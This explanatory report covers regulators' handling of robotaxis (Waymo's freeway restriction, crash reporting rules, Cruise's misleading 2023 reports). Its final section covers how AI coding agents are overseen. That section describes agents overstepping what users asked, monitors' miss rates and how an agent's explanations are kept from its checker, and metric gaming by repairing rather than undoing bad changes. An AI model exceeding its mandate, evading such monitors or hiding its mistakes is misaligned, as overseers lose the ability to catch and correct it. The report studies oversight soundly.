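Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix failed to recognize a freeway construction closure, and five similar events followed on April 19. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing them the next day. On May 18, seven Waymo cars entered active construction lanes on Bay Area freeways, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). The committee then restricted freeway driving, and Waymo paused all its freeway rides.

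In June, Waymo recalled the software in all 3,871 robotaxis that used its fifth-generation driving system. According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, a car could drive through a construction zone at speed, either because it failed to recognize the zone or because it wrongly gave priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway.

These incidents also exposed a gap in the DMV's new data. If a commercial robotaxi drives smoothly through a closed lane, without stopping or hitting anything, the data includes only the miles it drove. Officials have to learn about the incident elsewhere, such as from the recall filing, the highway patrol or a bystander's video.

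Waymo resumed freeway rides in late July, after saying it had updated the software and made other improvements. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Waymo said this caused no injuries or collisions. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

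The DMV restricted Waymo's driverless freeway operations on November 11, and the order became public on November 17. The department said the operations posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered areas where construction crews were working. According to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the order applies to both commercial service and driverless testing. Before the cars can return, Waymo must provide evidence that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operating domain. The DMV's statement gives no required mileage or maximum number of errors.

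Waymo went further than the order required and also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. It kept testing on freeways with trained staff in the driver's seat, in effect returning to the first testing stage there while its commercial service continued on other roads. According to the latest news reports, from November 18, the restriction was still in force and neither the DMV nor Waymo had given a date for the driverless cars' return to freeways.

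### Taking away one type of road

The April 2026 regulations let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its cars may drive. The department can therefore respond to a problem without banning the cars outright. In 2023, by contrast, Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to the California State Assembly.

A full suspension would have stopped all of Waymo's rides in California because of a problem seen on freeways. Waymo was providing more than half a million trips a week nationwide on surface streets alone, and many people had come to rely on it. Officials might reasonably hesitate to shut down a service of that size over incidents in which nobody was hurt. When they can suspend only the part that seems dangerous, a mistaken suspension does less harm, so they can act on weaker evidence.

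The restriction also still allows Waymo to collect data on freeways with safety drivers, which it can use to fix the problem. Waymo has a reason to fix it, because showing that the fix works can win back a valuable part of its service.

But construction zones and police directing traffic are also common on city streets, where Waymo's driverless cars are still allowed. The case for treating freeways differently depends on speed. Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Yeshiva University, said in TechSpot's *Waymo pulls driverless cars from highways nationwide after California ban* that freeways are in principle simpler to drive on because they have no pedestrians, cyclists or cross traffic. However, a mistake there is much more likely to kill someone. A car at 65 mph has almost seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph, so driving past the same cones puts a road worker in far greater danger.

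The restriction could also increase some risks, because trips that would have used a freeway now take longer and pass more pedestrians and cyclists. The DMV's choice still seems reasonable, since Waymo's good injury record suggests this added risk is small, and the danger to road crews was specific and recurring. But the department should count crashes on the replacement routes as well as incursions avoided when it evaluates the restriction.

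### Did the DMV act too late?

The most obvious criticism of the restriction is that it came after so many incursions. The counts above total 16 before the DMV's order, at least ten of them in California. Almost six months passed between the seven incursions of May 18 and the restriction. People were working in some of the closures, and luck may be part of the reason no one was injured.

In the DMV's defense, Waymo had stopped the freeway rides itself in May, and its cars were off the freeways for part of that time. A state order the next day would have made little immediate difference. Waymo had also identified a fault and changed the software. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car specialist, told reporters that California responded more firmly in November than regulators usually have with this industry.

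The DMV's handling of Waymo's return to freeways in July is harder to defend. Waymo had by then recalled its entire fifth-generation fleet over a fault that could kill road workers, so the DMV had good reason to treat the return as a new safety decision. The DMV says the November incidents happened despite "earlier restrictions and corrective actions", so it had not ignored the problem. But TechSpot reports that Waymo must now submit its next fix for regulatory review before the cars go back. Such a review in July might have found the weakness before three cars drove into the closure near Burlingame.

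A DMV review might also have missed the problem. Waymo presumably believed that its fix worked, and its engineers knew the software far better than any official did. A review would have been most useful if the DMV had asked for results from many work zones, including some that Waymo's engineers had not used to develop the fix. Otherwise, the company could have shown only that its cars handled the closures that had already caused trouble.

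The DMV could set the consequence in advance so that it doesn't have to rely on its own alertness next time. For example, a recall over a fault on one type of road could automatically suspend driverless operation there until the department had reviewed the remedy. This might make companies slower to issue recalls. The DMV could reduce the incentive to delay by reviewing fixes quickly and by also applying the rule when it learned of repeated incidents from someone other than the company.

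### What the CPUC proposes to change

When the DMV suspends or revokes a company's permit, the company also automatically loses its CPUC authorization to carry passengers. The freeway restriction left Waymo's permit in place, so its street service could continue with both agencies' permission.

The CPUC's existing decisions differ on what happens once the DMV restores a suspended permit. Its 2018 decision on pilot programs requires the commission to determine that service can safely resume. Its 2020 decision on paid service only bars the company from resuming before the DMV has acted.

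On September 4, 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) published a proposed decision that would settle how a company regains its CPUC authorization after the DMV suspends its permit. The company would have to show that the DMV had restored the permit and that it had fixed the problem behind the suspension. Staff could then restore the authorization, but could refer new policy questions or unresolved factual disputes to the commissioners. The proposal does not include restrictions sought by San Francisco's transport agency and by unions. The agency wanted to let staff restore authorization only for pilots with a human driver, and only when the suspension had nothing to do with safety or with misleading customers or the CPUC. The unions wanted state and local agencies to approve the company's return.

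The proposal would also make more operating domains public. Companies running driverless pilots, or paid services with a safety driver, would have to publish a map, a list of cities and counties, and the permitted hours, road types, weather and speeds. They would have to send the CPUC any changes within one business day of the DMV's approval. Tesla objected that operating domains contain trade secrets, but the proposal requires only these basic facts, most of which the DMV already publishes for driverless cars. San Francisco's county transportation authority had asked for notice before changes took effect, which would have given cities time to respond.

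The proposal also rejects a request from Los Angeles's transportation department that companies attest again to the 30 days of testing required for pilots when they add a road type such as freeways. Waymo replied that the requirement was meant to ensure that a new company had experience on the road, which an operating company already has, and the commission agreed.

Los Angeles was right that experience on streets is not enough to predict how a car will behave on freeways. But another 30 days of testing would probably not have revealed this fault, since the first incident in the recall filing came about five months after freeway rides opened to the public. Tests on a closed track, with many different arrangements of cones, barriers and lane closures, would have been more likely to reveal it.

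The commissioners could vote on the proposal as early as October 8, 2026, and it has no legal effect until they adopt it. It is unclear whether they have adopted it.

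## What must companies report after a crash, and what gets left out?

A company whose self-driving car crashes in California usually has to report it to both the state and the federal government. The company writes the reports itself and can ask to keep the most informative parts of the federal report from the public. It doesn't have to tell federal regulators how many miles its cars drove. In 2023, Cruise left the worst part of a crash out of its federal report, and it later admitted to a criminal charge for doing so.

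### The federal crash reports

The Standing General Order applies only to companies that NHTSA names, which numbered 106 in May 2026. A company must report a crash on a public road if its system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended, and the consequences were serious enough. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025, sets stricter thresholds for Levels 3 to 5 than for Level 2, where a human remains responsible for driving.

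| Most serious result of the crash | Levels 3 to 5 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to a hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or similar road user | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Within 5 days | No report |
| Other damage above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Other damage of $1,000 or less, if the company's car was the only vehicle involved or hit something | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
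| Other damage of $1,000 or less, if another vehicle hit the company's car | No report | No report |

The order can cover a crash even if the self-driving car doesn't touch anything. If a robotaxi brakes suddenly and the two cars behind it collide, an allegation that its braking contributed is enough. Companies that report late, incompletely or untruthfully risk penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

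Under the 30-second rule, a company can't leave out a crash on the grounds that its software handed back control just before the impact. The rule also covers crashes in which the driver was unsure whether the system was on. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), wants to shorten the window to five seconds, in line with European rules. Suppose a Level 2 system disengages on a curve, and a driver who had been looking at a phone leaves the road eight seconds later. If someone died as a result, the company would have to report it under the present rule but not under the proposed one.

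A long window includes some crashes that the human driver caused unaided. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, asked NHTSA to record which level of automation was in use immediately before impact, as well as whether the system had been on in the previous 30 seconds (IIHS, 2026). Researchers could then set aside the crashes in which a person was driving, and NHTSA would still receive reports of crashes that follow late handovers.

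The 2025 amendment eased the order's reporting requirements. Companies previously had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to file a report every month even if they had nothing to report. NHTSA estimates that the paperwork will now take the industry 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. But when a company files nothing, outsiders can no longer tell whether it had no crashes or failed to report them. California, by contrast, requires companies to submit its new monthly reports even when nothing happened.

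Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* points out that the amendment also ended reports of Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle needed towing but nobody went to a hospital and no airbag deployed. For Levels 3 to 5, NHTSA designed the $1,000 threshold to filter out cases where another driver bumped a stationary car. The threshold also filters out light rear-end collisions caused by a robotaxi stopping for no good reason. NHTSA accepts that a stationary car can contribute to a crash, but expects to learn more from the serious cases.

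### Crashes that companies don't hear about

The deadlines run from the day the company learns of a crash. Any source counts, including a lawsuit or a news story, and the company must report an allegation even if it hasn't verified it. But Consumer Reports (2026) warned that companies can use this definition of learning about a crash to avoid reporting, by saying they do not collect crash data from their cars.

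Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, its Level 2 system, but federal investigators found that the company had not designed this data collection to transmit information about crashes. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post. It learned of another in Philadelphia after a month, when the investigators called.

A carmaker that improves its data links will therefore seem to have more crashes. NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns about this. The problem is smaller for robotaxis, because the company usually operates the fleet and the cars record a great deal.

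Companies with good data links can still report crashes late. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into reports that Tesla had submitted months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA can still penalize companies for late reports under earlier versions of the order.

### What the public can't see

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but companies can ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within its operating domain, and the written narrative of what happened. NHTSA still sees all three. It also removes personal information from the published versions, including the exact date and the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number.

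The software version, the operating domain and the narrative are three of the items an outside researcher would most want. Researchers need the version to check whether crashes became more common after an update, and the operating domain to tell whether the car was driving somewhere its designers had not intended. The narrative often contains the only description of who did what. Companies are supposed to mark only the specific words they consider confidential, but IIHS asked NHTSA to stop allowing redactions of entire narratives. It also questioned why companies could black out road names, which other crash databases include.

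Companies have a case for withholding a software version or a technical detail that would help a competitor, but a much weaker one for withholding how a car moved on a public street, where any bystander could have seen it.

### The 2026 renewal

NHTSA needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to keep collecting the reports. It asked for comments in March 2026 and received fourteen, most in favor of continuing. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published that May, NHTSA asked to continue for another three years and declined to change what companies must report.

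The carmakers' alliance wanted NHTSA to end Level 2 reporting. It said that about half of new vehicles offered Level 2 systems by the 2025 model year, and that companies have to check every crash they hear about, including the many that turn out not to qualify. It argued that NHTSA should impose such a large burden only through a formal rulemaking. NHTSA replied that Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations. It is planning a rulemaking to turn the reporting order into a regulation.

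Other commenters wanted NHTSA to require more information, but it refused to add near misses, mileage or independent verification. It described the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a program for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and said it could ask for mileage when it investigated a company. It also said that verifying reports first would delay them, when it wants them while the evidence is fresh, and that it already compares them with police reports, news stories and complaints.

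NHTSA's answer on verification is reasonable for the first report, but it doesn't rule out auditing a sample of reports later. Its answer on mileage is weaker, because an early-warning system needs to distinguish a fleet that is crashing more per mile from one that is driving more, and companies operating in California already compile their mileage for the state.

### California's reports and the police notices

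Since 2014, companies testing self-driving cars in California have had to report every crash that causes a death, an injury or any property damage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). A light bump from behind that falls below the federal threshold can therefore still appear in the state's records.

Both systems rely on the company to report, but since July 1, 2026, California has also had police notices as a source. An officer who sees a self-driving car apparently break a traffic law can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", and the company must respond within 72 hours, Covington explains. The company can dispute what happened, but it can't keep the incident off the record by deciding that it doesn't count.

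The notices can also cover dangerous driving that hurts nobody, such as running a red light, which the crash reports miss, but an officer has to see it. The number of notices will depend on where police patrol and how willing they are to write them, so it would be a poor way to rank companies. A notice is more useful as a check on a company's account, or as a reason for the DMV to ask for the car's recordings.

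California's extra data may not last. The carmakers' alliance said it would support a national database on conditions that included a ban on separate state and local reporting. NHTSA also wants to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state laws. If the current federal reporting rules replaced California's, the public would lose the state's mileage figures and its reports of minor crashes.

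### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then drove about 20 feet, dragging her. She suffered serious injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the car had misclassified the impact as a side collision, so it tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car also failed to recognize that it was already in the outermost lane. Federal prosecutors said it also had not detected the woman beneath it.

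Human drivers and bad luck explain the first impact, so the dragging revealed the most about the car. Cruise's leadership knew about the dragging by the next morning. According to findings Cruise later published from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it had hired to investigate, more than 100 employees had been told before that day's meetings with officials. The table, based mainly on NHTSA's *Consent Order* and the prosecutors' account, shows what Cruise then gave to whom.

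| Date in 2023 | Recipient | What Cruise provided | Was the dragging included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2 to 3 | Journalists | A statement and an early video | No |
| October 3, morning | NHTSA | A spoken summary and a video that failed partway through | No |
| October 3, later | NHTSA | A copy of the full video | Yes |
| October 3, afternoon | NHTSA | The one-day written report | No |
| October 11 | NHTSA | The ten-day written report | No |
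| October 19 | CPUC | The full video, after a formal request for data | Yes |
| November 3 | NHTSA | An updated written report | Yes |

Cruise's staff had planned to play officials the full 45-second video and let the "video speak for itself", assuming that officials would notice the dragging and ask about it. Internet problems probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Bezawit Dilgassa, a CPUC analyst, declared under penalty of perjury that Cruise had not offered her the video before she requested information.

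The press received an incomplete account for a different reason. Cruise's employees did not know about the dragging when they issued their first statement. After they found out, they did not correct the statement or show journalists the rest of the video. Quinn Emanuel said the company's leaders had become fixated on making clear that a human driver had caused the crash.

### The penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging in its meeting with the department. Cruise then paused all its driving nationwide, and its chief executive left.

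Three financial penalties followed. The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be punished for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. Cruise offered $75,000 and better data reporting. On January 12, 2024, the commission's judge refused to send the dispute to a settlement process. According to Claims Journal (2024), Cruise raised its offer to the legal maximum, and in June 2024 the commission approved a penalty of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise had withheld information.

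In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its two incomplete reports. It reviewed its other crash reports and added missing details to four of them, which all covered low-speed crashes without severe injuries. It also agreed to report regularly for at least two years on its mileage in each zip code, its software updates and the traffic violations it knew about.

That November, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes a three-year agreement under which Cruise paid a $500,000 fine and prosecutors put the case on hold. They could revive it if the company broke the terms.

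This admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. The law firm relied heavily on Cruise's attempts to show the video, but the charge concerned the written report. Cruise had also chosen and hired the firm, though the firm severely criticized the company's approach to disclosure, calling it "passive, nontransparent" (Fortune, 2024).

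The omission was much easier to punish in a written report than in a bad video call, where people can argue about what appeared on screen. The federal form required a description of events before, during and after the crash, and Cruise's description stopped before the dragging. NHTSA had received the full video earlier the same day, so it could compare the report with the video.

The public would have had a harder time making that comparison. Cruise left the dragging out of the narrative, and the narrative is one of the three items that companies can still ask NHTSA to withhold.

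The penalties totaled about $2.1 million. Losing the right to operate was far more costly and happened within a month, while the fines took eight to thirteen months. The CPUC's maximum penalty was also less than many engineers' salaries, so a company deciding how candid to be after a crash would have more reason to fear the DMV.

### Why crash counts mislead

IIHS studied federal reports from 2021 to 2024 and identified 159 crashes serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police. Waymo's cars were involved in 89, Cruise's in 50, Zoox's in 10 and other companies' in the remaining 10. These counts don't show how often each company's cars crashed per mile. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company published its driverless mileage.

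NHTSA has shown that it can collect mileage data. Its agreement with Cruise required the company to report mileage by zip code, split by whether the system was on and whether a safety driver was present. That requirement was a remedy for one company's misconduct, but it is close to the monthly mileage by location that IIHS wants every company to report.

A count can also mislead over time, since a growing fleet may have more crashes even as its driving improves. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports. The monthly number of incidents stayed roughly flat between December 2020 and November 2024, but the number of incidents per mile that companies reported to the California DMV fell.

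That fall is weak evidence that the cars became safer. It was not statistically significant, since random variation would produce a fall at least that large about 27% of the time if there were no real trend. A few of the incidents happened outside California, but all the miles were driven there. The mileage came from the annual testing reports, which left out commercial driving, so the true rate may have fallen faster than the researchers estimated.

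They are more convincing when they compare the media-based list with the collision reports that companies must send the DMV within ten days. The correlation between the two was only 0.12, and allowing for delays in media coverage did not raise it much. The list never had more than four incidents in a month, while the DMV received as many as 22 reports. The DMV's figures also shifted in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023, but the media list showed none of these changes. Someone relying on news coverage would have learned about the famous crashes but little about how the number of reported collisions changed over time.

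### How Waymo's cars compare with human drivers

IIHS had to do a lot of work to make a fair comparison, even with Waymo's mileage. Its researchers first removed hundreds of duplicate records. They then discarded about a quarter of the unique records, from all companies, because the crash was not on a public road, a human was driving, or there was no real crash. They read the narratives of the remaining 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police.

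Sixty-four of those involved Waymo cars driving without a human, over about 50 million miles. According to Smart Cities Dive, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer crashes that caused injuries.

The method could bias the result in either direction. The researchers counted Waymo crashes that people would be expected to report, but counted human crashes only if someone had reported them. About half of all human crashes, and a third of those with injuries, go unreported, so the comparison may understate Waymo's advantage. It may also overstate that advantage, because the researchers left out cases in which someone complained of pain and then walked away, and some people would have reported those.

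In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) call this way of reading narratives "unsustainable" as fleets grow. Withheld narratives would make it harder still. The researchers also limit their conclusions to the driverless cars they studied, so the results don't cover Zoox or Tesla.

Waymo's own research covers more driving, over 220 million driverless miles. It found 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*. Serious crashes are rare, so this percentage depends on very few events. An earlier edition gave a reduction of 92%, or 35 fewer crashes, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 38. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 98%, even if the figure for humans is exact.

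The same edition reported 82% fewer injury crashes, almost exactly what IIHS found. The agreement is reassuring because IIHS did its own analysis and chose its own comparison with human drivers. But IIHS still relied on Waymo for the crash reports and mileage, so checking whether Waymo omitted any crashes would require police or hospital records.

### Do California's rules deserve credit?

There is little evidence that California's rules caused Waymo's low crash rate. The company's cars also did well in Arizona, which did not require companies to disclose their test results. IIHS compared Waymo with local human drivers in four cities:

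| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher, from a small sample |

Waymo's biggest advantage over human drivers was in Phoenix. If California's rules made a large difference, one might expect the biggest advantage to be in the two California cities. But these figures are not a fair test of the rules, because streets and drivers differ between cities. Police reporting also varies, and Streetsblog USA's *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that this may explain part of San Francisco's smaller gap. If people there report fewer of their crashes, human drivers will look safer than they are, and Waymo's lead will look smaller.

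Comparing states could also hide a benefit of California's oversight, because if the DMV's questions led Waymo to improve its software, its cars in Phoenix could improve as well. Waymo responded to the DMV's freeway restriction by stopping freeway rides in other states too, which shows that a California decision can affect service elsewhere.

The case for California's rules is stronger when we look at Cruise. The DMV took Cruise's driverless cars off the state's roads within weeks, and the company then stopped driving everywhere else. The DMV did this by suspending Cruise's permits, an option that a state without a permit requirement would not have had. It is hard to say how many crashes this prevented, because Cruise's mileage is missing from the federal data. But a study of the crash rate of the company still operating will miss the benefit of stopping one that regulators could no longer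 trust.

Lighter rules elsewhere also limit what one state can achieve. After a permit dispute with California, Uber moved its tests to Arizona, where one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. California's rules might not have prevented the death, since they would have required a safety driver and the car had one. Abraham and colleagues point out that Uber suspended its testing at once, so a company can also react to a disaster without losing a permit.

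IIHS's data end in 2024, so they can't show whether the safety cases and system-failure reports that California introduced in 2026 work. To find out, researchers would need every company's mileage in every state. They could then compare how each company's crash rate changed in California and elsewhere after the new rules took effect. Nationwide software updates would still make the comparison less clear, but researchers could at least include companies other than Waymo.

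## What could be counted for AI agents in place of disengagements?

For AI agents, the closest thing to a disengagement is an intervention, in which a person stops, corrects or takes over from the agent. An intervention rate has the same flaw as a disengagement rate, because it depends on the people watching as well as on the agent. Checking a random sample of the agent's finished work gives a better estimate of how often it goes wrong, but it takes a lot of effort and usually requires the company's cooperation.

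### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic's February 2026 study drew on two sources. The first was whole sessions from its programming agent, Claude Code, which showed when the agent started, stopped or asked a question, and when a user interrupted it. The second was 998,481 separate tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents on its models. Anthropic had no reliable way to link these calls into sessions, so it could study single actions in the API data but not whole tasks. A Claude model classified the data because privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading it themselves.

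Anthropic's own staff intervened less often over late 2025, while experienced users interrupted Claude Code more often than newcomers did, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows one prompt) compared with 5%. On the API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, showed some human involvement, compared with 67% for complex tasks such as writing a compiler. The API percentages are probably too high, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

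Many interruptions had little to do with errors. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

It also matters whether interruptions are counted per turn or per action. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a follow-up study of about 400,000 sessions, found that a prompt from an expert set off about 12 actions and a prompt from a novice about five. If the same were true of the experienced users and newcomers in the first study, newcomers would interrupt once per 100 actions and experienced users only 0.75 times, even though experienced users interrupt more often per turn. This calculation is only an illustration, because the first study grouped people by number of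 sessions and the second by apparent knowledge of the task.

### How auto-approve can halve the rate

Like a disengagement rate, an intervention rate depends on the difficulty of the work, the quality of the system and the chance that a person steps in. Suppose the invoice agent pays 10,000 bills a month and makes 200 mistakes. Clerks approve every payment and catch 60% of the mistakes. After the company switches on auto-approve, the clerks only skim a list of outgoing payments and catch 30%.

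| | Clerks approve each payment | Auto-approve, same agent | Clerks approve each payment, better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Share that clerks catch | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Interventions | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Interventions per 1,000 bills | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Mistakes that go through | 80 | 140 | 40 |

Auto-approve halves the intervention rate, but the agent makes just as many mistakes and 60 more of them go through. Replacing the agent with one that makes half as many mistakes would also halve the rate. Someone who sees only the intervention rate cannot tell which change happened.

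The fall in interventions by Anthropic's staff probably reflects some real improvement, since the agent became better at their hardest tasks. But the staff were also giving it more autonomy, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

The interruption rate can also change because people use the agent for different work. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. If people interrupt more often during repairs than during writing, this shift alone would lower the overall rate.

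People may also go along with an agent without noticing how much it influences them. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favor, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. When an analyst defers to the agent, no intervention is counted, whether or not the agent's choice was good.

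### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many actions stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August 2026. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, so they don't approve every kind of request so readily.

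Anthropic also tested attention directly. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users would. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the automated check its default. Still, the testers all worked in the same kind of artificial environment, so the setting does not easily explain why they caught fewer commands as sessions went on.

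The automated check, called auto mode, uses a second model to approve actions. This model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and blocks actions that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get an action approved. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the human.

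Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on August 14, 2026. Intervention rates from before and after that date are not comparable, because users now have far fewer chances to refuse an action. Apple's disengagement figures have the same kind of break in mid-2018.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't keep them safe. He also noted that the automated check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

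### What supervision requires

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), written for the research institute Data & Society, examines a computational biology lab that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. It concludes that people need four things to supervise an agent: knowledge of what it can and cannot do, a usable view of what it is doing, control over how it works, and the ability to step in before a failure does damage. Developers of the systems studied had concentrated on the ability to step in, for example by adding a pause button or a confirmation prompt, but a pause button is of little use to people who cannot tell when to press it.

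Passi and Singh also argue that more reliable agents can be harder to supervise, because people become complacent when failures are rare. A low intervention rate could therefore reflect both an agent that rarely fails and people who would miss a failure if one happened.

Requiring a human to approve every action would produce many clicks but perhaps little safety. Anthropic advised regulators against this and suggested they ask instead whether people are in a position to monitor agents and intervene. Anthropic sells autonomous agents, so this advice serves its interests, but the experiment with planted commands supports the advice.

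Planted mistakes could also make intervention counts more useful. If the invoice company added 50 harmless fake errors to the clerks' work and the clerks caught 15, it would know that they catch about 30% of mistakes. Dividing the 60 interventions by 0.3 gives an estimate of 200 mistakes, which is correct in this example. The estimate will be too low if the planted mistakes are easier to spot than the real ones. The company also has to exclude interventions where nothing was wrong.

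### Stops, reversals and alerts

Agents also stop on their own to ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Counting these stops is one way to learn something about how an agent handles uncertainty, but the developer can change the count by training the agent to ask more or fewer questions, much as a car company can change the threshold for automatic handovers. The count also leaves out mistakes the agent makes confidently. A better measure would be how often the agent asks when a task really is unclear.

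Another option is to count the actions that people later undo, such as a code change they remove or a payment they recover. This count would include some mistakes that nobody noticed at the time. But people also undo good work when they change their minds, and they can't undo a mistake they never discover. The worst actions may be impossible to undo, so the count could miss an agent's leak of a customer database. A company could also lower its count by having the agent repair a bad change with a new one instead of removing it.

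Unlike people, automated monitors can watch every action an agent takes. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and researchers, recommends them in *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, especially where the stakes are high, the action is hard to reverse or the agent has wide powers. It warns that a badly calibrated monitor can overwhelm people or miss critical failures.

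The number of alerts depends heavily on how the developer sets the monitor. Anthropic's automated check has a fast first stage, which on its own blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of actions that overstepped what the user wanted. Adding a slower second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The same agent doing the same work would therefore set off about 20 times as many false alerts with the first stage alone as with both. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

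Harmful actions are so rare that false alerts can far outnumber correct ones. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. At its error rates, the two-stage check would catch about 83 of them and wrongly block about 4,000 harmless actions. If the agent took half as many harmful actions, the number of alerts would fall by only about 1%.

Anthropic has published an alert rate for agents working inside the company. In August 2026, its monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, according to *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, an article by 杨 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. That comes to more than 21,000 blocked decisions in a month. The article cautions that this is not an error rate, because it includes only what the monitor stopped. At the payroll software company Gusto, about 10% of Claude Code sessions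 included at least one block. That figure can't be compared with Anthropic's because it counts sessions rather than decisions.

### Auditing a random sample

A company could pick finished tasks at random and have someone check each one carefully. The measured error rate would not depend on whether anyone noticed a problem at the time, so switching on auto-approve would not lower it. If reviewers checked 1,000 of the invoice agent's payments and found 20 mistakes, they could estimate an error rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2% to 3.1%.

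Small samples often miss rare errors. If one payment in 10,000 goes to a forger, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. Reviewers can partly solve this by checking a larger share of the riskiest actions, such as payments to a supplier whose bank details have just changed. They can then weight the results to match the mix of actions in the agent's normal work.

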